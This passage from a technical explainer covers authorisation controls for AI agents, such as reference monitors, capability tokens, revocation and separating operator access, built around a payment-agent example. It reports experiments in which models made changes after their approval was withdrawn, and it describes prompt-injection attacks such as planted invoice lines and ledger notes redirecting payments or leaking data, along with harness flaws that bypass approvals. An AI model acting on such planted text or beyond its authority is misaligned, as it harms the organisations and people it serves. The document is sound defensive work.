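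South and colleagues propose translating plain-language permissions into precise rules that people can audit. A language model could draft the rules from Ana's request, but it might misread her, so she should review and sign the rules rather than the request. The company should also generate the rules before the agent opens any invoices, because text in an invoice could otherwise influence the rules meant to protect against it.

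Nelson's draft bans natural language from the scope fields and proposes deriving the scope from a rehearsal in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated data and no real effects. Software records every operation the agent attempts, then drafts a list of permissions and a plain-language summary for the user to edit and sign. The user would need to edit a payment agent's draft, because the default settings prohibit payments.

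The rehearsal shows what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what the job requires. The draft can include an unnecessary operation, and it will omit one that only a rare kind of invoice requires. The draft also offers a guided mode that approves the observed permissions automatically. This saves time but removes the user's decision, which was the reason for having the user sign.

Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme keeps the original request, and they suggest having a language model score how far each later action has drifted from it. The score could flag a payment to supplier B during work on supplier A's invoices. They treat it as advisory, which is sensible because the model has to infer intent from text. They also call policy writing their scheme's biggest limitation, since a bad policy gives bad results even when it is enforced perfectly.

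When part of a request can't be written as exact rules, the agent can stop and ask. Nelson's draft allows this through an additional receipt for a single action outside the original scope. If supplier A sends an overdue invoice for 4,900 euros when its invoices are usually around 1,200, Ana could approve that one payment without raising the limit for the others. This works if such questions are rare, but if she gets forty a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them.

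## Checking permission when the agent acts

The agent may pay for T-1042 long after the admission check. Suppose the record passes that check at 14:50, and the agent then waits for the warehouse to confirm that supplier A's goods have arrived. At 15:00, the company moves Ana to another department and withdraws her right to order payments. The agent proposes the payment at 16:00. Ana's signing key still works because she uses it for other tasks, so even a second admission check at 16:00 would accept the record.

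The admission check also doesn't cover what the model proposes. It accepts a record ordering a payment of 1,200 euros to supplier A, but a hidden line in invoice 88, or an ordinary mistake, could make the model request a payment to supplier B. To catch either problem, the company has to check the requested payment just before making it.

### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every protected action and can refuse it. Ana's company would put one between the harness and the bank. The monitor lets an action run only if it comes with a capability token, which is an unforgeable, limited permission. Trusted software issues the token when T-1042 passes the admission check and stores it where the model can't read or change it. This token allows a payment of up to 1,200 euros for invoice 88, to supplier A's approved bank account, before 18:00.

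When the model proposes a payment, the harness passes the call to the monitor instead of running it:

```
on_tool_call(call, session):
    token = tokens[session]
    if token is missing, altered or expired:              refuse
    args = parse(call)
    if args.tool is not token.tool:                       refuse
    if args.invoice is not token.invoice:                 refuse
    if args.account is not token.account:                 refuse
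    if args.amount is not a number above 0
       and at most token.limit:                           refuse
    if current rights of token.author do not cover args:  refuse
    if not reserve(token.task, args.amount):              refuse
    run(args)
```

The monitor parses the arguments in the call itself and ignores the model's explanation of them, which may be wrong. If it permits the call, it runs it with the same parsed values that it checked. It treats any error as a refusal.

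The `reserve` function subtracts the amount from the task's remaining balance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that checking the balance and reserving part of it must be one indivisible step, like claiming a one-time number. If two payment agents each hold a valid grant for the same 1,200 euros, they can't both spend it, because they share one balance for T-1042.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar design, in which one component issues tokens and another verifies them immediately before each call. Each token belongs to one agent and one session. Agents can still message each other, but the messages don't transfer any permissions.

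The monitor works only if the agent has no other way to pay, so only the monitor should hold the bank credentials. If the harness has them too, the monitor can log a refusal but can't stop the payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes the related point that a decision to allow an action doesn't prove that the action depended on the decision.

Security engineers call the practice of checking every access "complete mediation", and they applied it to operating systems long before language models. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that enforcement at the moment of action, along with limits on combined actions, remains one of the main unsolved problems for agents.

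### T-1042 at 16:00

| Time | Event | Ana's payment rights |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Ana queues T-1042 | Up to 5,000 euros (version 7) |
| 14:50 | The record passes the admission check, and trusted software issues the token | Up to 5,000 euros (version 7) |
| 15:00 | The company withdraws her rights | None (version 8) |
| 16:00 | The model proposes 1,200 euros to supplier A for invoice 88, and the monitor refuses | None (version 8) |

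At 16:00 the token is genuine and has two hours left, and the account, invoice and amount all match. The monitor blocks the payment only because it looks up Ana's current rights. If it had checked only the token, supplier A would have received the money.

The company might not want this result. If Ana changed jobs, it may prefer to honour orders she gave while she still had the right to. If it suspects her of fraud, it will want to stop them all. The software can't infer the reason from the withdrawal, so whoever withdraws the rights has to choose which rule applies. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests recording which version of a grant authorised each operation. With version 7 recorded in T-1042's token, the monitor could apply either rule.

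### A list of tools is not a permission

Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, usually let the developer choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating and argues that it leaves the most important decision to the model. If the payment agent has a tool for making payments, the gate doesn't limit whom it pays or how much. (The name is unfortunate. The argument concerns lists of tools and doesn't count against capability tokens, which limit individual actions.)

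Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them restrict which tools are available, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are permitted before running it. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may do more checking than the public code shows.

In a demonstration, LangChain received a fixed tool call of the kind a manipulated model might produce. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a monitor that Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also blocks unlisted tools, amounts outside the permitted range, and calls that lack a required safeguard against repeats.

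ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks, including ones that used invisible characters and odd number formats. Mellafe Zuvic then gave an attacking model 40 attempts and told it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised requests. The other attempts were nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. This test is better evidence of resistance than a fixed list of attacks, but it covers only one attacker and few attempts.

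The prepared attacks also exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount because checking whether NaN exceeds a limit returns false. The monitor therefore has to confirm that the amount is a number within the permitted range, rather than only reject amounts that are too large.

ScopeGate's printed rules would be too broad for Ana's company. They apply to the whole agent rather than to T-1042 specifically, so a manipulated model could still pay a different approved supplier. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the rules to stay fixed during a conversation, which prevents an attacker from loosening them partway through. But taken literally, this also means that if a conversation started at 14:50, a withdrawal of rights at 15:00 would not take effect until the conversation ended.

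The monitor matters more if the company chooses a cheaper model. In a companion test, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups.

### Tool calls that no model made

Two flaws that became public in the summer of 2026, together called CoreBreak, let tools run without the model's request or the human approval that should have come first.

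The first vulnerability was in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. A harness typically loops, reading the latest message and running any tool call it contains. This is safe only if the model wrote the message. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user could submit a conversation whose last message already contained a tool call. The harness could then run the tool, bypassing the model and its "associated security controls".

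At Ana's company, anyone allowed to send messages to the payment agent could have used this flaw to submit a finished call paying supplier B. Even a model that refuses every attack couldn't have stopped the payment, because the call never reached it. A monitor in front of the bank would still have refused the payment because no token covered it. AWS doesn't specify which controls the flaw bypassed, but says a user could reach only the tools configured for that harness. AWS now rejects such messages and has applied the fix for all customers.

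The second flaw was in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which can make a tool wait until a person confirms the call. NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, calls the flaw "continuation forgery". An attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge a person's confirmation, and ADK would run the tool.

OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) reprints the list of missing checks from the CVE entry, which Google assigned. The kit didn't verify that the agent had the tool, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. A forged confirmation could therefore start an action that nobody had proposed.

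Comparing the confirmation with the original call fixes the mismatch, but an attacker who can write to the history might be able to plant a matching call too. Storing approvals outside the history and signing them, as with task records, would be safer. The monitor could then verify that Ana approved these exact arguments.

### Leong's sandbox test

In October 2026 Leong tested a monitor that controlled file deletions. Leong ran nine scenarios 50 times on each of three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 1,350 trials. Software issued any tokens before calling the model and never showed them to the model. The monitor compared each token with the path in the model's actual call. Permitted calls deleted real files in a test directory. Leong identified the changes by comparing the directory before and after, so the results didn't depend on the monitor's own messages.

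In some scenarios, a confused deputy had signed a stranger's request for a deletion:

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, outdated, repeated or unsigned record | 750 | The admission check rejected all of them before any model call |
| Deputy's request, no token | 150 | 123 attempted deletions, all refused |
| Deputy's request aimed outside the token's folder | 108 | 83 attempts to delete outside the folder, all refused |
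| Deputy's request aimed inside the token's folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
| Deletion approved by the owner | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Ordinary request, such as listing files | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 trials |

No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any trial. Of the 83 attempts, the hardest to stop were the 34 that used a symbolic link, a shortcut inside the permitted folder that led outside it. A simpler check that only read the path would have allowed all 34, but Leong's monitor followed the link first and refused them. For the same reason, the payment monitor compares account numbers rather than suppliers' names.

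The monitor worked correctly when it allowed the 31 deletions inside the folder, because the token permitted them and the monitor could not detect that a stranger had prompted the request. If Ana's agent held a token for any payment to supplier A up to 5,000 euros, a planted request could trigger a payment just as easily. Issuing a token only for a payment that Ana has ordered greatly limits what a thief can do, but it doesn't help if someone has tricked Ana into ordering it.

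Leong describes the experiment as a test of functional correctness. A record signed with the wrong key will fail the same comparison every time, so 150 trials with wrong keys show little more than one would. The deputy trials show more, because the monitor had to handle calls that real models wrote. But these trials used 16 prepared requests, and no attacker revised them after a refusal. The zeros therefore indicate that the software worked as Leong designed it to, but they don't measure how long it would withstand an attacker searching for a weakness.

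Leong's separate set of prepared attacks found one weakness. A record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check because its calculated age was negative. Exploiting this would have required the signing key, and Leong fixed it.

The monitor's list of protected actions was also incomplete. It omitted a code-execution tool that Gemini called three times. The calls had no effect because the sandbox returned a dummy result, but a real tool missing from the list could have run without a check. The experiment did not test stolen keys, simultaneous requests or revocation, so it can't show what would happen to T-1042 at 16:00.

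### Authorisation at the moment of commitment

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies approvals that disappear before the agent acts. It proposes commit-time authorisation, which requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes lasting effect. The approval must still be valid and must cover this action. Depending on the action, the rule may also require that the facts behind the approval are still true, that earlier steps are complete, and that nobody has cancelled this route to execution.

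All of these parts must belong to the same justification. If J is a justification and s is one of the required parts, the rule is

∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

A faulty monitor might test ∀s ∃J instead, which accepts each part from a different justification. Suppose Ana approves invoice 88 for 1,200 euros, and supplier A then replaces it with a version for 1,900. Ana approves the new version, then withdraws that approval but forgets to withdraw the first. The faulty monitor finds a valid approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), so it pays 1,900 euros that no valid approval covers. Santos-Grueiro built test cases of this kind but did not find such a case in a real product.

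Simpler failures occur in practice. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed by the developers, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent platform OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the person approving it. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it.

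In one of those five, which resembles T-1042, OpenClaw ran a queued action even though someone had tightened the policy after the action was approved. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action to the machine that will run it, so a policy change after delivery could still come too late. The collection doesn't show how common such flaws are, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

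Even a check one second before the payment leaves a gap, because the company could withdraw Ana's rights during that second. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small systems by withdrawing permission after a check had succeeded. All three unauthorised changes went through when the systems rechecked permission in a separate step before acting. When the systems checked permission and made the change in one indivisible step, they refused all three.

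This is fairly easy if Ana's rights and the payment orders are in the same database. If they are in separate systems, in Santos-Grueiro's design the approval system issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The payment system uses up the reservation in the same step that releases the payment.

A reservation can remain valid briefly after the rights behind it are withdrawn. If it lasts τ seconds and both systems' clocks are accurate to within ε, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and accurate clocks, a withdrawal of rights takes effect within about ten seconds. A monitor that accepted T-1042's token until 18:00 would have left Ana's old rights usable for three hours. Outside banks are unlikely to accept such reservations, so the company would have to treat releasing the payment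 order as the point of commitment and send the order immediately.

### Models that carried on after approval ended

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would stop by themselves. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. With no monitor in place, the models completed this many tasks without authorisation:

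| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests.

The first column is a harder test than it looks because the agent wasn't shown some of the changes. It could find them with the status tool, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool consistently. Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but they have to arrive before the model acts. Most of Qwen's failures in that column happened because it had already sent the change when the notice arrived.

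With a monitor in place, the number of unauthorised changes fell to zero for every model. The design guaranteed this, because the monitor and the scoring applied the same rule. The useful finding is how often the monitor would be needed, which an ordinary test of task success might not reveal. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, the official scoring gave full marks to agents that made changes after losing permission, because it checks only the final database.

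### Work that has already left the agent

If the agent has already passed the work on, withdrawing Ana's rights may come too late for the monitor to stop it. For example, the payment agent might have scheduled the transfer with an outside payment service, which will send the money at 17:00. Even if the company cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and shuts the agent down, the service may still send the money.

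Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why an agent's work can continue after someone tries to stop it. Cancelling a task often only requests that it stop. Revoking a token doesn't necessarily stop work that a service has already accepted, and ending a process leaves its scheduled jobs in place.

Their remedy is to retire the current version of Ana's authority, so no one can issue new permissions under it. Every service that can carry out a protected action then installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything still relying on the old version. Each service also reports what it accepted before its fence was in place, and the company accounts for messages that were in transit. If any of this information is missing, the status is "indeterminate", because missing information doesn't show that the work has stopped.

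In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went ahead in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the authority without fences. With fences, the systems blocked the action, even after a restart. The tests were small and used no real outside services. The method requires every service to support a fence or reliably report what it has done, which an ordinary bank may not do. It also can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

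Some work connected with Ana should be allowed to continue. For example, if Ben, the finance director, had independently ordered the payment of invoice 88, the payment could continue on his authority. Zhu and Wang require the system to record this change of authority explicitly, so that Ana's withdrawn rights don't stay in use unnoticed under Ben's name.

### The cost in refused work

A monitor can also block payments that the company wants. In Leong's sandbox, only 120 of 150 deletions that the owner had approved went ahead. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 25 of the 30 failures, because the test's limit on output length often cut off its answers. With a higher limit, it succeeded in 49 of its 50 trials, bringing the total to 144 of 150. Making the agent more capable also made it more useful to the attacker, as the higher limit raised the number of trials with deletions prompted by the deputy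 from 31 to 36 of 42.

Another of Leong's tests used a cruder defence that disrupted legitimate work much more. Software filtered requests by labels for their source, which cut the attack success rate from 18.5% to zero. But the filter also blocked every legitimate request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool, so a payment agent with this filter would be safe mainly because it no longer made payments.

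Mellafe Zuvic reports that ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls. That is encouraging, but ten calls are too few to rule out a true refusal rate of one in four.

If the company defines the conditions for an approval too broadly, the monitor can refuse legitimate changes. In Santos-Grueiro's main study of changing approvals, the monitor refused no legitimate changes in tasks where nothing had happened to the approval. But in a test with LangChain, each approval was tied to the version of an entire record, and changing a field the agent had never read caused several refusals for every model. If T-1042 depended on supplier A's whole record, a new phone number at 15:30 would block the payment. Making it depend only on the bank account would avoid this.

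Heavy use of one record causes a similar problem. In one test, 16 workers each had approval to change the current version of the same record. When they all tried at once, the first change created a new version and invalidated the other 15 approvals. Longer reservations didn't help. A company that pays many invoices from one supplier should therefore avoid tying them all to a record that every payment changes.

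The checks take little time. An operation of about 50 milliseconds took, on average, less than a millisecond longer with Santos-Grueiro's monitor than with a simpler authorisation check. The delay comes from sorting out refusals. In 42 of the refused cases, there was a permitted way to finish the task, such as completing a missing step. Agents found it in only 9 (Qwen) to 30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) of those cases. They did better with explicit instructions. When programming tasks named an approved fallback, the three strongest models used it in 11 of 12 cases.

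The monitor can also hold a doubtful action for a person to review. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) insist that a later approval must trigger a new check against current facts. If Ben approves a held payment at 17:00, the monitor should check again whether someone has already paid the invoice. Their experiments covered only creating drafts for review, so this second check remains untested.

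If the agent retries a payment, a unique payment reference can stop the bank from paying twice, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a service may block a duplicate without revealing whether the first attempt succeeded. The monitor should keep the 1,200 euros reserved until the bank confirms the outcome, even if this delays payment to supplier A.

A refusal of T-1042 at 16:00 leaves two hours before the deadline. The monitor should return an error to the model and also alert someone in the finance department, so that Ben can queue a new order in time.

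## Separating operator access from the agent's input

The monitor compares each payment with limits the company sets. If the payment agent can open the page for setting those limits, a hidden instruction in invoice 88 could lead it to raise them before it pays, and the monitor would then approve the payment. The company therefore has to ensure that text the agent reads cannot change the agent's controls.

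### Three channels

An agent receives settings and text through three channels:

- **Configuration** determines what the agent can do. It includes the agent's tools, spending limits, trusted keys and standing instructions.
- **Task submission** orders a particular piece of work, such as T-1042.
- **Reading material** is everything else the model sees on the job, such as invoice 88, search results and stored notes.

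Few people should be able to change the configuration, because a change affects every later task, while a submitted task affects one payment. The agent can take facts from reading material, such as the amount due, but should never take permission from it. The agent should treat "pay supplier B" as an order if Ana submits it, but only as reading material if it appears in an invoice.

Surapani and colleagues make a similar distinction with two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from. A mailbox belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to open it and then reads text that strangers wrote.

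### Two keys, two people, two processes

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which underlie this separation. Under least privilege, every program and user works with the fewest permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake. Under separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

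Clark and Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), took a related rule, separation of duty, from accounting. Their example is a purchase, in which different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson also wanted to stop anyone who creates or certifies a procedure from running it on live data.

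A small company doesn't have enough staff to permanently assign each step to a different person. Under dynamic separation of duty, Ben can submit some payments and approve others, as long as he never does both for the same payment. Nash and Poland, responding to Clark and Wilson, report that businesses use this rule and that software can enforce it efficiently.

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, separates the process that handles network data from the one that holds privileges. Originally, the process that read strangers' network data also had full control of the machine, so one bug could give an attacker that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they moved the network handling to an unprivileged process, which has to request anything sensitive from a privileged monitor. If it needs a signature made with the server's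 private key, the monitor returns the signature but never the key.

The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. About two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, now runs without privileges. Provos and colleagues found that the separation would have contained several serious bugs, including some unknown when they wrote it. They changed about 2% of the existing lines and added roughly 3,000. Logins took about 0.77 seconds with or without the separation.

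The payment agent resembles OpenSSH's unprivileged process because it reads text from strangers and should have to request anything sensitive. But OpenSSH's programmers could list every legitimate request in advance, while the right payment differs from task to task, so the payment monitor also needs a capability token for each task.

### Who may do what

These principles lead to the following permissions for Ana's company. Suppose Ben, the finance director, can approve payments Ana has prepared that exceed her limit.

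| Role | Change limits | Submit tasks | Approve tasks | Edit queued tasks | Read the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Yes, with a second administrator | No | No | No | Yes |
| Task author (Ana) | No | Yes, but needs approval above 5,000 euros | No | No | Her own tasks |
| Approver (Ben) | No | Only tasks that someone else approves | Yes, except his own | No | Tasks he submits or may approve |
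| Outside contributor (supplier A) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Worker process | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent | No | Only within its current task's authority | No | No | No |

If Ana could raise her own limit, it would not restrict her. With the same access, Ben could raise the amount at which payments need approval and avoid the check on his own tasks, and Supplier A could increase what the company can pay it. A bug in the worker, or a planted instruction that the agent follows, could also remove the limit that should stop the resulting payment.

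**Submitting tasks.** An administrator who could also submit tasks might raise a limit, pay an accomplice and lower the limit again. Even without that permission, the administrator could invent an employee with payment rights and submit tasks under that name. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that finding out whether someone can open a file also means checking whether they can change the rule about who may open it, whether they can change who controls that rule, and so on. A second administrator should therefore confirm changes to people's rights as well as changes to limits.

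A supplier can request money by sending an invoice, but the company decides whether to pay. The worker only needs to take tasks out of the queue. If it can't add tasks, a bug in the worker can't create new ones.

**Approving tasks.** If Ana could approve her own tasks, approval would add no protection. An administrator who could approve tasks could set the limit and then approve the payment that uses it, and supplier A could approve its own invoice. The worker has no basis for judging a payment. The agent has read the invoice, which may have misled it, so its approval would not be independent.

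**Reading the log.** Administrators need the log to investigate faults. Ana and Ben see only the entries relevant to their work because the rest may contain other suppliers' prices and bank details. Supplier A shouldn't see those details either. The worker only needs to add entries. The agent doesn't need to read the log because the harness gives it the results of its own calls. Access to the full log would give a manipulated model other suppliers' details and a record of which payments the monitor refuses. It would also expose the model to any hostile text in the log.

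### Why nobody edits a queued task

Suppose Ana notices at 14:30 that invoice 88 is for 1,250 euros, not 1,200. If she edits T-1042, her old signature no longer matches. She can sign it again, but a worker may already have read the old amount. If the task had needed Ben's approval, his approval of 1,200 euros might now appear to cover 1,250. Anyone investigating later would also find two different orders under one number.

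Ana should instead queue a new task, T-1051, marked as replacing T-1042. The queue cancels the old task and accepts the new one in one indivisible step, but only if no worker has started T-1042. If one has, the queue rejects T-1051 and alerts Ana, since otherwise supplier A could receive both payments. Any approval process must restart for T-1051.

### Keeping operator credentials away from the agent

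A developer might give the payment agent a browser in which Ana is already logged in to the dashboard, so that it can look up invoices. A hidden line in invoice 88 could make the agent queue a payment to supplier B from Ana's account. If the dashboard's server signs tasks for whoever is logged in, the forged task could pass both the admission check and the monitor, just as if the agent had read Ana's signing key. Ana would be listed in the log as the person who queued it. With an administrator's login, the agent could also change the limits.

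The agent therefore needs its own account, in this case with read access to invoices and nothing else on the dashboard. An instruction not to use Ana's account wouldn't be enough, because the model might not follow it. The company should also look for less visible copies of her credentials, such as saved passwords and keys in configuration files. If Ana runs the agent on her laptop under her own user account, it can probably open most of the files she can.

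### Tasks that an agent creates

Agents sometimes have good reasons to add to the queue. If supplier A's goods haven't arrived, the payment agent might queue "check the delivery again at 16:00". The new record should name the agent as its author and T-1042 as its parent. It can have at most the authority T-1042 has left, so it must expire by 18:00 and any payment must come out of the same 1,200 euros.

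Without this rule, an attacker could use a task with few permissions to create one with more. For example, a stranger could send an invoice that makes the agent reading it queue a payment its own task didn't permit. The rule limits that agent, like the mail service that signed a stranger's order, to proposing payments for Ana to order herself.

If the company wants routine invoices paid without Ana's involvement, it can explicitly authorize the invoice reader's task to pay them. For example, the task could allow payments of up to 500 euros to approved suppliers when the invoice matches a purchase order. An attacker could still exploit this permission, but the company would have set its limits.

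Restrictions should pass to the new task as well. A task that lost email access because it read confidential data shouldn't be able to queue a child task that receives the same data and can send email. The company also needs to cap how many tasks can descend from one order, because two agents could otherwise keep creating work for each other.

### One application, several services or two approvers

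The company could enforce the permission table in one application, whose code checks each user's role. This is the cheapest arrangement, but the application usually has a database account that can change everything. A flaw in the task form could therefore expose the limits too, much as the flaw in Lilli's search function apparently exposed its system prompts.

The company could instead run separate services for configuration, submission and execution, each with its own account. The submission service could add tasks but not change limits, and the worker could only read tasks and mark their progress. This separation fails if all three services share one password or one powerful cloud account.

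The third arrangement requires a second person to approve a payment before it goes out. It can be added to either of the other two. The table shows it in a single application, where it is easiest to build.

| What goes wrong | One application with roles | Separate services | Two-person approval in one application |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over Ana's account | The thief can order payments up to her limit | The same | The thief also needs Ben's approval |
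| A flaw in the task form exposes the form's database account | The attacker can change tasks, limits and rights | The attacker can add tasks but can't change limits or rights | The attacker can also mark tasks as approved |
| One administrator acts dishonestly | The administrator can give an accomplice payment rights | The same, unless different people run the services | The administrator can appoint an accomplice as approver |

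The two stronger arrangements address different failures, so a company that makes large payments needs both. Ben should also use his own device to sign the exact record he approves, so that a flaw in the application can't produce an approval he didn't give.

### When a second approver helps

A second approver offers the most protection if the risks to the two accounts are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief has a 2% chance of taking over each of Ana's and Ben's accounts in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of taking over both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

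But both accounts might depend on the same password manager, or on one administrator who can reset both passwords. Let c be the chance that a shared failure exposes both accounts, and p the chance that each falls separately if there is no shared failure. Then

P(both) = c + (1 − c)p²

The table keeps the risk to each account at 2% and changes only how much of it is shared.

| Invented case | c | p | Chance that the thief gets both accounts |
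|---|---|---|---|
| No shared failure | 0% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Half the risk is shared | 1% | About 1.01% | About 1.01% |
| All the risk is shared | 2% | 0% | 2% |

If Ana and Ben share no risk of failure, adding Ben cuts the risk to one fiftieth of what it was with Ana alone. If half the risk is shared, adding him halves it, and if all of it is shared, adding him doesn't reduce it. Separate login devices and separate recovery procedures may therefore help more than a third approver who uses the same system.

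Ben also has to read what he approves. If he approves a quarter of payments without looking, a thief who controls only Ana's account has a 25% chance of getting a given payment approved. Even with fully independent accounts, this raises the thief's overall chance of success in one attempt from 0.04% to about 0.53% (0.0004 + 0.0196 × 0.25).

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare published a design in August 2026 that keeps the three channels apart. The design, described in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, starts with a task template, a reusable definition of what a kind of task may do. A person or an authorised program then starts a task from the template. The task can do only what the template, the person who started it and the agent service all allow, and any rules on the data and services involved restrict it further.

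If Ana's payment system used Cloudflare's design, a template might allow payments of up to 10,000 euros, but a task that Ana started from it would be limited to 5,000. Nothing the agent reads could raise that limit. Work that needs wider authority requires a newly authorised task, and changes to a template apply only to future tasks. The harness holds the key needed to use the task's credential, and the model never receives that key.

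The design can also withdraw permissions during a task. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. At first, the agent is allowed to send support requests to the processor. When it fetches the report, the system withdraws that permission before the model sees the contents. The agent then reads a note planted in a ledger, with instructions to attach the full account history to a support request. The harness refuses the request, and the network separately blocks a direct connection.

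Silverlock's design is meant to make these two barriers fail independently where possible, so that a bug in the harness doesn't also open the network. But both rely on the same policy and record of the task's state, so an error in either could affect both barriers. The system must also stop work if the policy or the record is unavailable. The design blocks some harmless actions when its rules are too coarse.

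The paper describes an architecture and reports no tests of it. It also does not resolve the problem of an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Ben's task lets the payment agent read salary data, the agent might later reveal it in an answer to Ana. Silverlock suggests running each person's work separately or restricting the agent to data that everyone may see, and acknowledges that either option makes a shared agent less useful.

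### GitHub's rules for its coding agent

GitHub offers a coding agent that works in the background and proposes changes for people to review. At first, people could trigger it unintentionally by commenting on its proposals. After users complained, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* (2025) that the agent would respond only when someone with write access to the project mentioned @copilot.

According to GitHub's current documentation, the agent never receives comments from people without write access. It can push code to only one branch, and it can't approve or merge its own changes. The person who requested a change can't approve it either, which preserves separation of duty in projects that require an approval. Without that requirement, the requester could presumably merge the change alone.

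An outsider can still write an issue (a bug report or request). If a project member assigns it to the agent, the outsider's text becomes part of a task the member has authorized. GitHub removes hidden text from issues before the agent reads them, but the member still has to judge the visible text.

The separation is weaker for automations, which run the agent on a schedule or after certain events. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, anyone with write access can create one and choose its instructions, triggers and tools, so the same permission lets a user configure the agent and give it tasks. The creator can also edit an automation without going through code review. Even the project's administrators can't see another user's automations, although they can see the resulting sessions.

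Several rules limit the damage. GitHub makes automations available only in private or internal projects, and organisations can turn them off. By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access, though the creator can choose to accept them. An automation might also open an issue that triggers another. GitHub interrupts part of this chain by requiring human approval before a project's automated build and test jobs run on the agent's changes.

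GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) describes a newer feature that lets a comment start an automation if it contains text chosen by the automation's creator. Like a secret phrase in a prompt, the chosen text is easy to copy, so protection has to come from checking who wrote the comment.

GitHub also separates credentials in Agentic Workflows, a related product. According to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows*, the agent has read-only access and no secret keys, and a separate job holds the credentials for making changes.

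### Allowlists for agents that take orders by chat

Some people give their agents tasks through chat services such as Telegram. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts these messages only from accounts on a sender allowlist and silently drops the rest. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user adds an account by messaging the bot, receiving a code, and approving that code in the Claude Code session on their computer. A stranger who knows only the bot's name can't approve the code.

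Organisations on Anthropic's business plans also control whether their staff can use this feature, so permission to send tasks doesn't include permission to open a new channel for them.

OpenClaw, the platform used in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, has separate allowlists for direct messages and groups. Its documentation advises letting every member of a group trigger the agent only if the user trusts them all. The allowlist determines who can start the agent, but by default the model also receives quoted and earlier messages from people who aren't on it. When a listed user replies to a stranger's message, the model may therefore receive the stranger's text along with the task. OpenClaw has a setting that filters this text out.

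Two flaws in OpenClaw from March 2026 show how easily such lists can admit the wrong people. OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) describes how the list of people who could give commands also accepted the identifier of a whole conversation. If an operator had listed a group chat, its participants could gain permission to give commands. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) describes how someone approved only for direct messages could also pass the check for a group. OpenClaw's developers considered this second flaw a limited inconsistency, but it could be more serious for a payment agent, because someone allowed only to ask questions in private might be able to submit tasks elsewhere.

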